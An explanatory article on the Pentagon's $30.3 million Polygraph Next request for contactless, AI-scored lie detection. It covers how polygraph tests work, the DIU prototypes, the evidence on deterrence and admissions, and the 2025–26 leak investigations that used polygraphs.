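# The Pentagon's $30.3 million request for an AI lie detector

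## The budget request and the polygraph test it would change

A polygraph is an instrument that records a person's breathing, pulse, blood pressure and sweating while they answer questions. The word also refers to the test that uses it, in which an examiner compares the person's reactions to different questions and judges whether they lied. American police have used versions of the test since the 1920s, and federal security agencies give it to job applicants and staff who handle secrets.

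The US Department of Defense, which the current administration also calls the Department of War, wants to develop a successor to the polygraph. Its budget for fiscal 2027 includes Polygraph Next, a programme planned to cost $30.3 million over five years. The new system would take bodily readings without attaching anything to the person, and software would help to score them. News reports also use the name Polygraph+, which belongs to a prototype project the department began in 2023. The Pentagon hopes the new test will be more accurate and reliable, but many scientists who study lying doubt that better equipment can achieve this, because they think the weakness is in the test's logic rather than its sensors.

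### The money and where it stands

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs background checks for the federal government, would run the programme. The agency asks for $6.42 million in 2027 and then between $5.65 million and $6.45 million a year up to 2031, according to *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026). Congress votes on defence spending a year at a time, so only the 2027 figure, about a fifth of the total, is strictly a request now before Congress. The later figures are projections, which the Pentagon can raise, cut or drop in its next budget.

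This is very little money by Pentagon standards. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the summary volume for research and development, puts the department's total research request for 2027 at $343.7 billion, so Polygraph Next accounts for roughly one dollar in 53,000. It makes up a larger share of DCSA's $89.2 million research request, about 7 per cent.

The summary volume is dated April 2026, as is a procurement volume from the same set, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026). The DCSA research volume that contains the polygraph item therefore probably dates from April too. Few people outside the Pentagon noticed the item for months. The trade publication Inside Defense reported it first, and MIT Technology Review and The Next Web followed on 25 September. By then, the Pentagon had given polygraph tests to about 50 Joint Staff officers in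 a hunt for leakers. If the April date is right, the request came months before the September headlines and may not have been a product of that hunt.

It is harder to say which budget line holds the money. The summary volume divides DCSA's research among four lines, and none has "polygraph" in its title. Two are plausible. One is the Countering Threats Automated Platform (line 0302609V), which would grow from $5.03 million in 2026 to $11.71 million in 2027. That rise of $6.68 million would cover Polygraph Next with a little to spare. There is also a precedent for putting such work there. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization* traced nearly $8 million that DCSA moved into the same account from an older line called Insider Threat, which had funded its research on detecting deception. (An insider threat is the risk that someone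 with authorised access leaks, spies, sabotages or does violence.)

The other candidate is Defense Joint Counterintelligence Activities (line 0305146V), which would grow from $1.80 million to $6.75 million. The increase is too small to cover Polygraph Next, though the full line is just large enough. It too has a history with polygraphs, having funded outside reviews of the Pentagon's earlier modernisation projects, according to HigherGov's budget summary, *Defense Joint Counterintelligence Activities*. The platform is the slightly likelier candidate, but this is inferred from the totals.

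Two annual bills affect the request. The defence authorisation bill sets policy and approves spending levels, and the defence appropriation bill supplies the money. House appropriators released their version of the appropriation bill in June (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*). The House passed its authorisation bill in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release the last five of its 2027 funding bills until 16 November.

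Neither defence bill had become law by 7 December, more than nine weeks into the fiscal year. Senate leaders were then trying to combine the authorisation bill and temporary government funding in one year-end measure, while House leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill, according to Rosenberg (2026) in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*. Existing funds were to run out on 11 December. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Appropriations Committee, expected another stopgap until February or March and was "not hearing anybody talking about actually getting the appropriation bills done". A stopgap holds agencies at existing funding levels and normally bars the Pentagon from starting new programmes, so Polygraph Next would have to wait if it counts as new. The wait can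 be long. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the armed forces spent all of fiscal 2025 on stopgap funding.

Congress has made no known decision specifically on the polygraph money. A change to so small an item would appear in the line-by-line funding tables that accompany the bills, but seldom in committee or newspaper summaries. Its absence from those summaries therefore does not indicate that either chamber has accepted the request.

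### What the agency wants to build

DCSA's stated aim is to "modernize federal polygraph and credibility assessment technologies". "Credibility assessment" is the Pentagon's wider term for any technique for judging truthfulness from bodily or behavioural measures, including the polygraph. The term entered official use with a directive that FAS's *DoD Adds "Credibility Assessment" to Polygraph Program* (2007) reported at the time. Officials defined the field there as using such measures to "test the agreement between an individual's memories and statements". The definition assumes that bodily measures can do this, which critics of the polygraph deny.

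As Stanciuc describes the budget document, DCSA names several pieces of technology:

- standoff sensing, which means taking bodily readings from a person without attaching a device;
- scoring by artificial intelligence and machine learning, along with automated scoring more generally, in which software turns the recorded signals into a score or verdict;
- decision aids, which show a score or advice to a human examiner, who still makes the decision;
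- cloud storage and data analysis tools, with which the agency would refine the software.

DCSA lists both automated scoring, in which software produces the verdict, and a decision aid, which leaves the verdict to a person. It has not said publicly which it would put into service or which sensors it would use. It did not answer MIT Technology Review's request for details, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest. The agency names two uses, vetting staff and "insider threat detection".

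In a 30 September statement to Sternstein (2026), reported in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, DCSA said that its active polygraph research does not include generative AI or large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It also ruled out voice analysis, the coding of facial expressions and the search for "micro-expressions", which are very brief facial movements, though it will keep monitoring those fields. The AI lie detector is therefore probably a program that learns from past recordings which patterns of breathing, pulse and sweating to score as deceptive. Some doubt remains because declassified slides showed researchers developing models to find "deceptive speech" in spoken and written language, and DCSA did not address those models in its statement.

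The agency's expertise in this area is at its National Center for Credibility Assessment, at Fort Jackson in South Carolina. The centre trains federal polygraph examiners, oversees federal polygraph programmes and researches new methods, including eye tracking. DCSA took over its operations in 2021 (Leishman, 2021, *DCSA Takes Operational Control of Credibility Assessment Service Center*). The centre's research funding has been erratic. The old Insider Threat line, which it shared with an office that collects reports on risky employees, fell from $19.8 million in 2019 to $2.0 million in 2020, rose to $12.5 million in 2024 and then dropped to zero, according to HigherGov's *Insider Threat*. The request would make funding steadier, at about $6 million a year for five years.

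### How a polygraph test runs

A polygraph session often lasts two hours or more, and most of it is conversation. Suppose someone has leaked a classified document to a reporter, and an examiner is testing one of the officials who had access to it.

In the pre-test interview, the examiner explains the instrument, obtains consent, and asks about health, sleep and medication. The examiner and the official then discuss the matter under investigation, and the examiner reads out every test question so that none comes as a surprise. The official has to be able to answer each question with a plain yes or no, so the examiner rewords any that the official can't answer that way. If the official mentions having once described the document to a colleague without clearance, the question becomes "Apart from what you have told me, did you discuss that document with anyone outside the office?" People sometimes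 make damaging admissions at this stage, before the examiner has recorded anything.

The examiner then attaches the sensors. Two flexible tubes around the chest and abdomen stretch with each breath. A partly inflated cuff on the upper arm picks up the pulse and relative changes in blood pressure. Electrodes on two fingers pass a tiny current through the skin, which conducts better as the sweat glands become active. Many examiners also put a pad on the chair to register movement, since a person trying to beat the test may tense muscles or press down with the toes. A computer draws the signals as side-by-side lines, which examiners call charts.

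The test itself mixes several kinds of question. Relevant questions concern the matter under investigation, such as "Did you give that document to a reporter?" Irrelevant questions, such as "Are the lights on?", let the signals settle. The method depends most on comparison questions, which ask about a vaguer and more common failing, such as "Before this year, did you ever betray the trust of someone who relied on you?" Almost everyone has, but the examiner has used the pre-test interview to make that awkward to admit, and expects a "no" that is false or at least uneasy. In another version, the examiner tells the person to lie when asked about a trivial offence.

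Examiners expect an innocent official, who has nothing to fear from the question about the reporter, to react more strongly to the one about trust. They expect the leaker to react more strongly to the question about the reporter, because it poses a real danger. The examiner looks only at the difference between one person's reactions to the two kinds of question, because no particular pulse rate or amount of sweat signals a lie. The test's accuracy, which remains in dispute, depends on whether guilt causes that difference.

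An examiner waits about 25 seconds between questions because bodily reactions take time to rise and fade. Ten questions take about four minutes. The examiner usually goes through the list at least three times, so a verdict may be based on about 12 minutes of recording.

To score the charts, the examiner compares the reaction to each relevant question with the reaction to a nearby comparison question. On a common scale, each pair gets a value from −3 to +3, which is negative if the relevant question drew the larger reaction and positive if the comparison question did. The examiner scores three measures separately (breathing, sweating, and pulse with blood pressure), so three relevant questions asked in three rounds produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 values, whose sum can range from −81 to +81. One widely used rule for a test about a single event treats a total of −6 or lower as deceptive, +6 or higher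 as truthful, and anything in between as undecided. A total close to zero relative to the full range can therefore be enough for a verdict. Because the examiner judges the size of many reactions by eye, two examiners can reach different totals from the same charts.

In tests about a known event, federal examiners traditionally report "deception indicated", "no deception indicated" or "inconclusive". In screening tests, they use the more guarded "significant response", "no significant response" or "no opinion". A second examiner normally reviews the charts before the result becomes final.

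When the charts suggest deception, the examiner interviews the official further, identifying the question that raised concern and asking for an explanation. This can turn into an interrogation, and it may produce a confession, an innocent account of why the question was upsetting, or nothing. The interview doesn't use the sensors, but the official's belief in them may strongly affect the outcome.

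The DCSA plan would change only part of this procedure. Standoff sensing would replace the tubes, cuff and electrodes, and algorithms would take over some or all of the scoring. The agency's published list includes nothing about the questions, the interviews or the reasoning that connects a strong reaction with a lie.

### Screening tests and tests about one incident

Questioning people about the leaked document is an example of a specific-incident test. Investigators know that something happened, only a limited group of people could have done it, and the examiner can ask precise questions about it. Sometimes a confession or other evidence later establishes who was guilty. Researchers call this independent knowledge ground truth, and they need it to measure how often a test is right.

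In a screening test, the examiner is not investigating a known offence. Applicants and serving staff answer broad questions, typically about espionage, sabotage, unauthorised disclosure of classified information and secret contact with foreigners. Some agencies also ask about serious crime, drug use and lies on security forms. A strong reaction to the question about foreigners could come from a spy, someone who forgot to report a cousin abroad, or someone who finds the question frightening. The examiner often has to run a second, narrower test to find out which. Few results can be confirmed, because a spy who passes may go undiscovered for decades and an honest applicant who fails rarely gets the chance to prove their honesty.

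The two settings also differ in base rate, the share of people tested who are lying about the matter in question. If five people had access to a document and one leaked it, the base rate is 20 per cent. Among thousands of employees answering a routine question about espionage, it is probably a small fraction of 1 per cent. The Joint Staff tests fall in between, because they concerned known disclosures but covered about 50 officers, most of whom presumably had nothing to do with the disclosures.

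Vetting is a form of screening, and so is searching for insider threats, unless an incident prompted the search. But most research on polygraph accuracy concerns tests about specific incidents, where the questions are more precise and liars are more common. DCSA is therefore proposing to develop its new instrument mainly for the kind of test researchers know least about.

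## The Pentagon's case for a new instrument

The Pentagon's main complaint about the polygraph is that people still do most of the work by hand. In 2023, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, invited companies to propose prototypes for Polygraph+. It wrote that trained evaluators had to "manually prepare, gather, and analyze data from polygraphs", according to DefenseScoop's *Defense Department moving to automate polygraph processes*. DIU wanted a system that would outperform the existing one and reduce "the potential for human error and bias".

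Polygraph examiners train for at least 12 weeks at the National Center for Credibility Assessment, according to Bassett (2025) in *DCSA polygraph, a step closer to a more trusted workforce*. For four of those weeks, the centre needed more than 30 volunteers a week as practice subjects. The centre oversees 30 federal programmes, so a tool it adopted could spread well beyond the Pentagon.

DefenseScoop linked the project to a backlog of security clearances. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, has found that agencies missed their time targets for nearly every phase of the clearance process. But faster scoring would probably do little to reduce the backlog, because a polygraph is only one step in the process and many clearance holders never take one. Even instant scoring wouldn't shorten the interviews, which take up most of a session. To save much time, the Pentagon would also have to automate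 part of the questioning, which DCSA looked into in 2024.

Officials can point to the success of automation elsewhere in vetting, but the comparison with lie detection is weak. Agencies used to reinvestigate cleared staff every five or ten years, whereas DCSA now checks criminal and other records continuously. In 2024 Mark Livingston, then the agency's acting deputy director, said these checks found possible problems about seven years sooner for people with secret clearances and two years and seven months sooner for those with top secret clearances, Biometric Update reported. If an automated check turns up an arrest, an analyst can confirm it by reading the court file, but there is no such record for checking whether a high polygraph score was correct.

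The Pentagon's case also rests on the polygraph's age. The department has used its polygraph "without updates for decades", according to Potomac Officers Club's *DIU Developing Enhanced Credibility Assessment Tool*. MIT Technology Review, which was otherwise sceptical of the plan, also found that the technology had barely changed since its invention, according to *Media Monitor*. This exaggerates a little, since computers long ago replaced pens and paper rolls, but an examiner from the 1950s would recognise the sensors. The sensors are also intrusive. Bassett, who volunteered as a practice subject, felt a heartbeat through the arm because of the cuff's pressure. Supporters of contactless sensing hope that people will talk more naturally without such reminders of the test.

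DIU's case is stronger on human error and bias. Unlike examiners, a fixed program gives the same recording the same score every time. DCSA could also run the program on thousands of old recordings to check whether its scores were unfair to some groups, which would be impractical with human scorers. But examiners can influence a test before there is anything to score. An examiner who already suspects an employee may press harder in the pre-test interview or choose weaker comparison questions, and the software would score the resulting reactions.

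The research also has a defensive purpose. The National Center for Credibility Assessment (NCCA) reported "a marked increase" in approaches from sellers of new instruments and arranged demonstrations to learn what the products could do. Companies will keep making these offers whether or not the Pentagon develops anything itself, and an agency without its own test results has to rely on the seller's. Even someone who doubts that lie detectors work could support paying for the Pentagon to run its own tests.

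### What DIU asked for in 2023

DIU divided the project into three lines of work. Companies could bid alone or in groups, as Rascon reported for the trade publication MeriTalk.

DIU's first aim was to measure breathing, heart rate, blood pressure, the skin's electrical activity, pupil size and eye movements, preferably without touching the body, using equipment such as thermal or depth-sensing cameras. It required companies to validate these sensors against the measures examiners already use. For example, a company might film someone who is also wearing the arm cuff and check that the camera detects the same pulse. A match would show that the camera can read a pulse, but it would not be evidence that a faster pulse means a lie.

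The second line was data fusion and automated scoring. Data fusion means combining signals recorded at the same time, so that a change in breathing and a change in sweating contribute to one result. DIU asked for an automated scoring option "in lieu of" scoring by humans. It also wanted software that could accept new kinds of sensor and identify new signs of deception. A program can find such signs by searching old recordings for patterns that separate liars from truthful people, provided someone knows which people lied.

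The third line was a display for the examiner, such as a dashboard of readings and scores that would support decisions "in real-time". Examiners now score the charts after recording them, so a live display could change the test considerably. An examiner who saw a high score during the session might become more suspicious, and the person being tested might notice and react in later answers. DIU would have to test the display and the examiner together, because a program that scores old recordings well could still make a live examination worse.

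DIU also expressed interest in natural language processing, software that interprets speech or text. DIU did not include it among the three lines, but it reappeared in later Pentagon documents.

According to DefenseScoop, the department expected to use credibility assessments in four settings:

- vetting new personnel;
- deciding whether existing staff should have access to classified or special information;
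- judging whether sources are credible;
- interviewing people in criminal investigations.

The list includes both screening and tests about specific incidents, so good results with criminal suspects would not show that the same system works on recruits.

DIU's requirement that the system exceed "performance achieved by current capabilities" is hard to apply. Performance could mean accuracy, speed or ease of use, and the wording in press reports includes no target figure. If it means accuracy, evaluators first have to know how accurate the present test is, which researchers dispute. The intelligence agencies had faced this problem before. Alexis Jeannotte, a manager at their research arm, IARPA, said that the agencies needed standard procedures for evaluating both new and existing tools, according to ExecutiveGov. IARPA ran an open contest to find better evaluation methods.

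The validation rule also limits what the cameras can contribute. A camera that perfectly reproduces the cuff's readings gives the examiner no new information, so any gain in accuracy would have to come from better scoring, additional signals, or calmer subjects.

DIU planned three phases. In the first, companies would have their sensing and scoring benchmarked, including through computer tests and usability trials. The second would consist of laboratory validation and repeated revisions. In the third, the department would accredit the system to run on its networks and put it into service.

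These evaluations matter more because of the type of contract DIU used. It was an "other transaction", an agreement exempt from many federal purchasing rules, and DIU chose companies through a "commercial solutions opening", in which it describes a problem and invites firms to propose solutions. In a conventional purchase, the Pentagon might hold one competition for a prototype and another before buying the product in quantity. Here, once a company successfully completes its prototype, the department may award it a production contract without a second competition. DIU told bidders that such a contract could be "significantly larger" than the prototype agreement and that several defence organisations could use it.

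This saves time and gives small companies a reason to take part. A product could also go into wide use without competing at the production stage, so it matters a great deal who decides that a prototype has succeeded, and on what evidence. No production contract for Polygraph+ is publicly known.

### The companies and their results

DIU picked two companies in 2023. Presage Technologies says it can measure heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras, a technique it developed for medical assessment. Altec Research specialises in devices that monitor signals from the body. Stanciuc reported that Altec's prototype tracks head movement, facial skin temperature and pore activity. Tracking pore activity presumably replaces the polygraph's finger electrodes, since both respond to sweating. The published descriptions cover most of what a polygraph records, but they omit blood pressure, pupil size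 and eye movements, all of which DIU had requested.

The companies were to work with NCCA, the office of the under secretary of defence for intelligence and security, and four universities: Carnegie Mellon, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Maryland and Columbia. The universities would evaluate the prototypes, which DIU expected within two years. According to Potomac Officers Club, they would check compliance with health care industry standards, the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and its rules for accrediting and fielding equipment. A system could meet all these standards and still be unable to tell a liar from a truthful person.

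The evaluators may have tested that as well. DIU's plan included laboratory validation, and there are signs that it involved human volunteers. The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security paid for reviews of DIU's polygraph projects by officials who protect people taking part in research, according to HigherGov. Such reviews cover an experiment's ethics and legality, not whether it went ahead or what it found.

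No accuracy figures for either prototype are known to be public. In July 2024, Feathers, a journalist at Gizmodo, asked the Pentagon for the two companies' bids and any research results on the accuracy of their technology (*DIU credibility assessment open solicitation submissions*, 2024). The department sent an interim response and later a final one, both as attachments. Its covering emails don't show what the final response contained, so the department may have released results, withheld them or told Feathers that it had none.

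The prototypes should have been ready around the end of 2025 under DIU's timetable. DCSA's request for five more years of development money suggests that they did not go straight into general use. The results may have been disappointing, or they may have been good but needed a larger trial.

DCSA continued its separate work on eye tracking after an unclear result. NCCA first tested EyeDetect, a commercial system that uses infrared cameras to measure pupils and eye movements while a person answers questions on a screen. By 2022, EyeDetect had reached live trials at the Defense Intelligence Agency, with "mixed results", according to Biometric Update. NCCA then commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory to build a scoring algorithm that the government would own. Congress added $3 million in fiscal 2023, and the Maryland laboratory and Texas A&M University took on further evaluation.

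Continuing after mixed results can be reasonable, particularly if the sensors work and the scoring is at fault. Congress had also required DCSA to evaluate such systems. But the agency told Biometric Update only that it expected to give its findings "to decision makers", without promising to publish them. Outside researchers need the data to judge whether the new algorithm corrected the old one's mistakes.

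### What DCSA has ruled out

The eye-tracking work, like the polygraph, measures bodily reactions. Some Pentagon researchers have also looked for deception in what people say and how they say it. As of July 2026, the department had been preparing AI tools to judge trustworthiness from text, voices and faces, according to declassified slides and earlier official statements that Sternstein described in Defense News. When Defense News asked about criticism from lawyers, scientists and AI auditors, DCSA distanced its polygraph research from much of this work.

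DCSA excluded generative AI, large language models, vocal analysis, micro-expressions and facial action coding from "active research and development" for an effort called Modernizing Polygraph. It did not address the slides' "deceptive speech" models, which might not fall into any of those categories. Such a program could take an interview transcript, count features such as hesitations, vague wording or changes of tense, and calculate how closely the pattern resembles that of known liars. It would not be generative AI, because it would generate nothing, and it could be far smaller than a large language model. If it used only the words, DCSA might not regard it as vocal analysis, which usually refers to the sound of the voice. The agency's statement could therefore be accurate even if research on deceptive speech were continuing.

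In an earlier notice seeking information from universities, DCSA (2024) described a possible system that would combine bodily measurements with features of a person's language and use both "to direct credibility assessment interviews". For example, if someone's wording and breathing both changed during a question about foreign travel, the system might prompt the examiner to ask more about the travel. This kind of automation could shorten interviews, which better chart scoring would not do. The agency planned to have experts in AI and large language models explore the idea.

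That plan appears to conflict with the 2026 statement, but there are innocent explanations. The notice was market research and did not guarantee a contract, so the work may never have begun. DCSA may also have tried language models and dropped them, or assigned them to a different project.

The Pentagon's changing project names make this harder to sort out. Besides Polygraph+, Polygraph Next and Modernizing Polygraph, there is a Reimagining Polygraph initiative in the office of the under secretary for intelligence and security, according to HigherGov's *General Support to OUSD(Intelligence and Security)*. That office was also a partner in Polygraph+, so some of these names may describe the same work. DCSA's assurance was about Modernizing Polygraph, and whether it covers every related project is unclear.

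Federal interest in detecting deceptive speech extends beyond DCSA. The Performance Accountability Council, an interagency body for vetting reform, sponsored a RAND Corporation study of whether machine learning could spot deceit in simulated background interviews. Marek Posard, one of the researchers, said the tools "can work in a controlled environment" and called for more field testing, according to ASIS's *Sweet Little Lies*. No known evidence connects the study with the models in the slides. The simulated setting was much easier than real vetting, because researchers running a simulation can know who is lying.

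The table compares the Pentagon's earlier interests with DCSA's 2026 statement.

| Technology | Earlier interest | DCSA's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contactless readings of the body | DIU sought them in 2023 | Included in the Polygraph Next request |
| Automated scoring of those readings | DIU sought it in 2023 | Included in the Polygraph Next request |
| Eye tracking | DIU sought it in 2023; NCCA tested EyeDetect | Not among the stated exclusions |
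| Large language models | DCSA planned to explore them in 2024 | Excluded from active research |
| Analysis of voices and facial expressions | Slides and earlier statements described tools for voices and faces | Vocal analysis, facial action coding and micro-expressions excluded from active research |
| Other models for detecting "deceptive speech" | Researchers were developing them, according to the slides | Not addressed |

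The broad design is fairly clear, but DCSA has not said publicly whether it will build on the Presage and Altec prototypes or start again with other equipment. It also has not explained what kind of algorithm would do the scoring or whose recordings it would be trained on. It has not published an accuracy standard that the system must meet before examiners use it on employees.

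## The case for polygraphs as a deterrent and a source of admissions

Some defenders of the polygraph argue that, whatever its accuracy, people who expect a test behave better and people who take one confess things they would otherwise hide. Tom McCuin, a retired Army Reserve officer who writes for the careers site ClearanceJobs, relayed the view of a friend in the intelligence community that the machine is "often little more than a prop" and that the mere threat of using it produces admissions. McCuin concluded that trying it on leakers was "worth a shot".

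The argument has four steps:

1. Employees believe that the machine will probably expose a lie.
2. Fear of exposure stops some of them from leaking or spying, and keeps some bad risks from applying for jobs.
3. During the test, the same fear leads people to disclose misconduct that the agency would not otherwise have discovered.
4. The gain in security is worth more than the tests cost, including the harm they do to honest employees.

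None of these steps requires an accurate machine. If a test catches one leaker in five but employees think it catches four in five, they will act on the higher figure.

For a polygraph to deter leaks, officials have to believe that it can tell the guilty from the innocent. If an official thinks that leakers fail 80 per cent of the time and honest people 10 per cent, then leaking appears to raise the official's risk of failing by 70 percentage points. If the official thinks everyone has a 30 per cent chance of failing, leaking appears to add no risk, so the test gives the official no reason to keep a secret, though it may still be frightening.

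The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review that concentrated on screening at the Department of Energy's laboratories, contains the most careful assessment of this argument. It separates a test's validity, meaning how well it distinguishes lies from truth, from its utility, meaning benefits such as deterrence, admissions and public confidence. The review concludes that polygraph testing probably has some utility, based on field reports and indirect evidence, but it found no direct scientific evidence. According to the review, any technique would have such effects if people believed that it was likely to catch liars and that failing it would have serious consequences for them.

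Deterrence is especially hard to measure because nobody can count the leaks that officials decided against. An agency could compare offices that use random tests with similar offices that don't, but it could count only the leaks that were discovered. Admissions are easier to count, so they provide most of the evidence.

### What people admit

The Pentagon's best-known figures come from a study for the under secretary of defence for intelligence. In the year 2010–11, the department gave 43,434 polygraph tests, most of them to screen applicants and staff, and recorded 3,903 admissions of misconduct, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That is about nine admissions for every 100 tests, but the share of people who admitted something may have been different, since one person could take several tests or make several admissions.

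The admissions ranged from minor security violations and undisclosed foreign contacts to serious felonies. The Pentagon's researchers wrote that, most often, the information "would not have been known" without the polygraph. If even a small fraction of the 3,903 admissions concerned serious crimes or contact with foreign spies, the tests were valuable.

But the total counts a forgotten form the same as a felony. The study also had no comparison group, so the researchers could not know how much the same people would have revealed in a thorough interview without the instrument. The National Research Council found that agencies were inconsistent about whether a screening test was meant to detect major security violations or draw out admissions of any size. A programme judged by admissions could look successful because it collected thousands of minor ones, even if every spy passed the test.

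British trials compared convicted sex offenders who took polygraph tests with others who did not. In a voluntary trial, 70 per cent of offenders made new disclosures relevant to their treatment or supervision at their first polygraph test, compared with 14 per cent of a group that took no test. The gap was narrower in a later mandatory pilot, where 76.5 per cent of tested offenders disclosed something, compared with 51.2 per cent of the others. Tested offenders also made about twice as many disclosures in total.

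These results are better evidence that polygraph sessions bring out information than the Pentagon's count is. They may not carry over fully to federal employees, because the offenders had known convictions and their supervisors knew which behaviour to ask about. *Not 'very English'* (Kotsoglou and Oswald, 2021) also raises a legal objection to the practice, criticising the penal system in England and Wales for using a "long-discredited" instrument to extract damaging statements from people on release.

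### Whether the machine or the interview produces the admissions

The British trials compared a whole polygraph session with no session. To find out what the instrument contributes, researchers would have to keep the interview the same and change only the machine. Psychologists can do this with a method called the bogus pipeline, in which they attach someone to an inert device that the person believes is a working lie detector. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily when attached to a real polygraph than to a fake one. This doesn't prove that the two work equally well, but it means that admissions cannot be counted as evidence that the sensors work.

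JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, made the same point in a joke about voice stress analysis, which is supposed to detect lies in a speaker's voice. The Federation of American Scientists (2021) reported that the group suggested a foil-covered cardboard box would be far cheaper and could still make people more likely to tell the truth.

Examiners also do a great deal to obtain admissions. *U.S. Joint Security Commission Report Includes Polygraph Considerations* (1994), published in the trade journal *Polygraph*, reprints the commission's description of the examiner as a trained investigator, usually highly skilled in interrogation, who encourages the person to "come clean" on each relevant question and explores significant admissions fully. A skilled interrogator would probably learn something from a nervous subject in two hours even without a polygraph or other equipment.

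The real instrument could still help by showing the examiner which answers to challenge. But many people have something to admit on most of the topics, so an examiner who challenged them on a randomly chosen question would also get some admissions. An admission that follows a strong reaction therefore doesn't by itself show that the charts detected the secret. Researchers could test whether the charts help by giving some examiners the subject's real charts and others a stranger's charts, then comparing how many admissions investigators later confirmed. No such trial on Pentagon employees is publicly known.

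The value of Polygraph Next depends partly on whether real charts lead to more confirmed admissions. If they do, better sensors and scoring might lead to even more. If they don't, the Pentagon could probably get the same benefit by spending the money on training interviewers.

### The leak investigations of 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon's recent leak investigations test the argument outside routine screening. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's chief of staff announced an investigation into "recent unauthorized disclosures" of national security information. He wrote in a memo that personnel could face polygraphs and that anyone found responsible would be referred for criminal prosecution, according to AP's *Pentagon is the latest agency to announce a leak investigation*. The Pentagon had already described plans to expand polygraph testing of personnel with access to leaked information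 in a 1999 report.

The FBI confirmed in April 2025 that it was also using polygraphs on employees to find leakers (NPR, *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers*, 2025). That month, the Pentagon fired three senior officials during its own leak inquiry. According to a former Pentagon spokesman, none of the three had taken a polygraph beforehand, and nobody had told them why they were fired. Their dismissals are therefore not evidence for the tests.

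By October 2025, the Pentagon was planning random polygraph tests and strict nondisclosure agreements for its headquarters. According to documents obtained by the Washington Post, the agreements would cover more than 5,000 people in Hegseth's office and the Joint Staff, the military's central planning and advisory body. Random tests fit the deterrence argument better than tests given after a leak, because everyone always faces some chance of being tested. It is unclear whether the Pentagon carried out the plan. ClearanceJobs (2025) noted that the plan had become public through leaked memos, and that many jobs close to the secretary and the Joint Chiefs already required polygraphs, although contractors were more likely to face them than uniformed personnel.

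The largest known round of tests followed reports in July 2026 that the United States was rationing missile interceptors after months of war with Iran. In August, investigators polygraphed about 50 military officers and civilians on the Joint Staff and asked whether they had given unauthorised information to journalists, according to *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026), which relayed a New York Times report of 4 September.

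Investigators tested roughly 3 per cent of the Joint Staff, which has between 1,500 and 2,000 members, according to Deccan Chronicle's *50 US Military Officials Face Lie Detector Tests Over Leaks* (2026). Those tested included some of the military's highest-ranking officials, according to sources cited in CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was not tested. Analysts and unnamed officials told the two news organisations that testing on this scale in a leak investigation was rare and perhaps unprecedented.

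The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, would not discuss "internal personnel or investigative matters". He said the department takes all leaks of classified information "extremely seriously and investigates accordingly", according to AFP's *Top US military officials face lie-detectors in hunt over leaked munitions data* (2026). In these remarks he defended investigating leaks, which few people dispute, but gave no reason for choosing polygraphs.

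As of early December 2026, the Pentagon is not publicly known to have found any leaker through these tests. The nearest claim of success came from Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem, who said in March 2025 that her department had identified two leakers, SpaceWar reported, but that statement alone does not establish that a polygraph identified them. AntiPolygraph.org, which campaigns against the test, asserts in *Pentagon Plans Random Polygraphs for Leakers* that a polygraph has never solved a documented federal leak investigation. Agencies keep many such investigations secret, so outsiders can't confirm this.

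In 1982, Pentagon investigators polygraphed the Defense Resources Board, which had about 30 members, to find the source of a leak. They did not find it, and they wrongly accused John Tillson, the Pentagon's director of manpower management. He was cleared only after the reporter who had received the leak assured the defence secretary that Tillson was not the source.

The record since 2025 also offers little support for the claim that polygraphs deter leaks. The munitions reports appeared about 16 months after the first threat of polygraphs, and officials then spoke anonymously to reporters about the tests. Some people were plainly not deterred, though there might have been more leaks without the tests.

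Admissions are also hard to get in a leak investigation. An applicant who admits to past drug use may still get the job, but an official who admits to leaking classified information risks prosecution. The 2010–11 figures came mostly from screening, so they are weak evidence of whether a guilty official on the Joint Staff would confess.

### Whether the benefits are worth the cost

Brian O'Neill, who took about a dozen polygraphs during a 27-year career at the CIA, accepts much of the argument that polygraphs produce admissions. He wrote in Defense One's *The Trump administration’s lie-detector campaign is more likely to hurt than help* (2025) that the polygraph's power lies in "creating the conditions under which deception is confessed". McCuin's friend would agree, but the two differ over whether those confessions justify the practice.

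O'Neill, who had overseen vetting and the hiring of analysts, described how the method can harm good candidates. An examiner mentions an anomaly in the charts, and a strong applicant responds by volunteering a minor security lapse or drug use from decades ago. The admission would not be disqualifying, but it changes how officials judge the applicant's trustworthiness. O'Neill also knew of agencies that halted clearances after strong reactions to questions about drugs or foreign contacts, even though nobody ever documented disqualifying behaviour.

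O'Neill feared that using polygraphs to hunt leakers could discourage employees who worry about being suspected from raising problems with colleagues and superiors, and could take investigators' time away from more serious threats. After the Joint Staff tests, O'Neill warned in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026) that polygraphs can appear to convey certainty.

The National Research Council also worried that fear of a false result from screening might lead employees to resign and keep people with scarce skills from applying. It expected the productivity of security organisations to suffer too. An agency doesn't see the leaks that screening deters or most of these losses, so estimates of both the benefit and the harm are partly guesswork.

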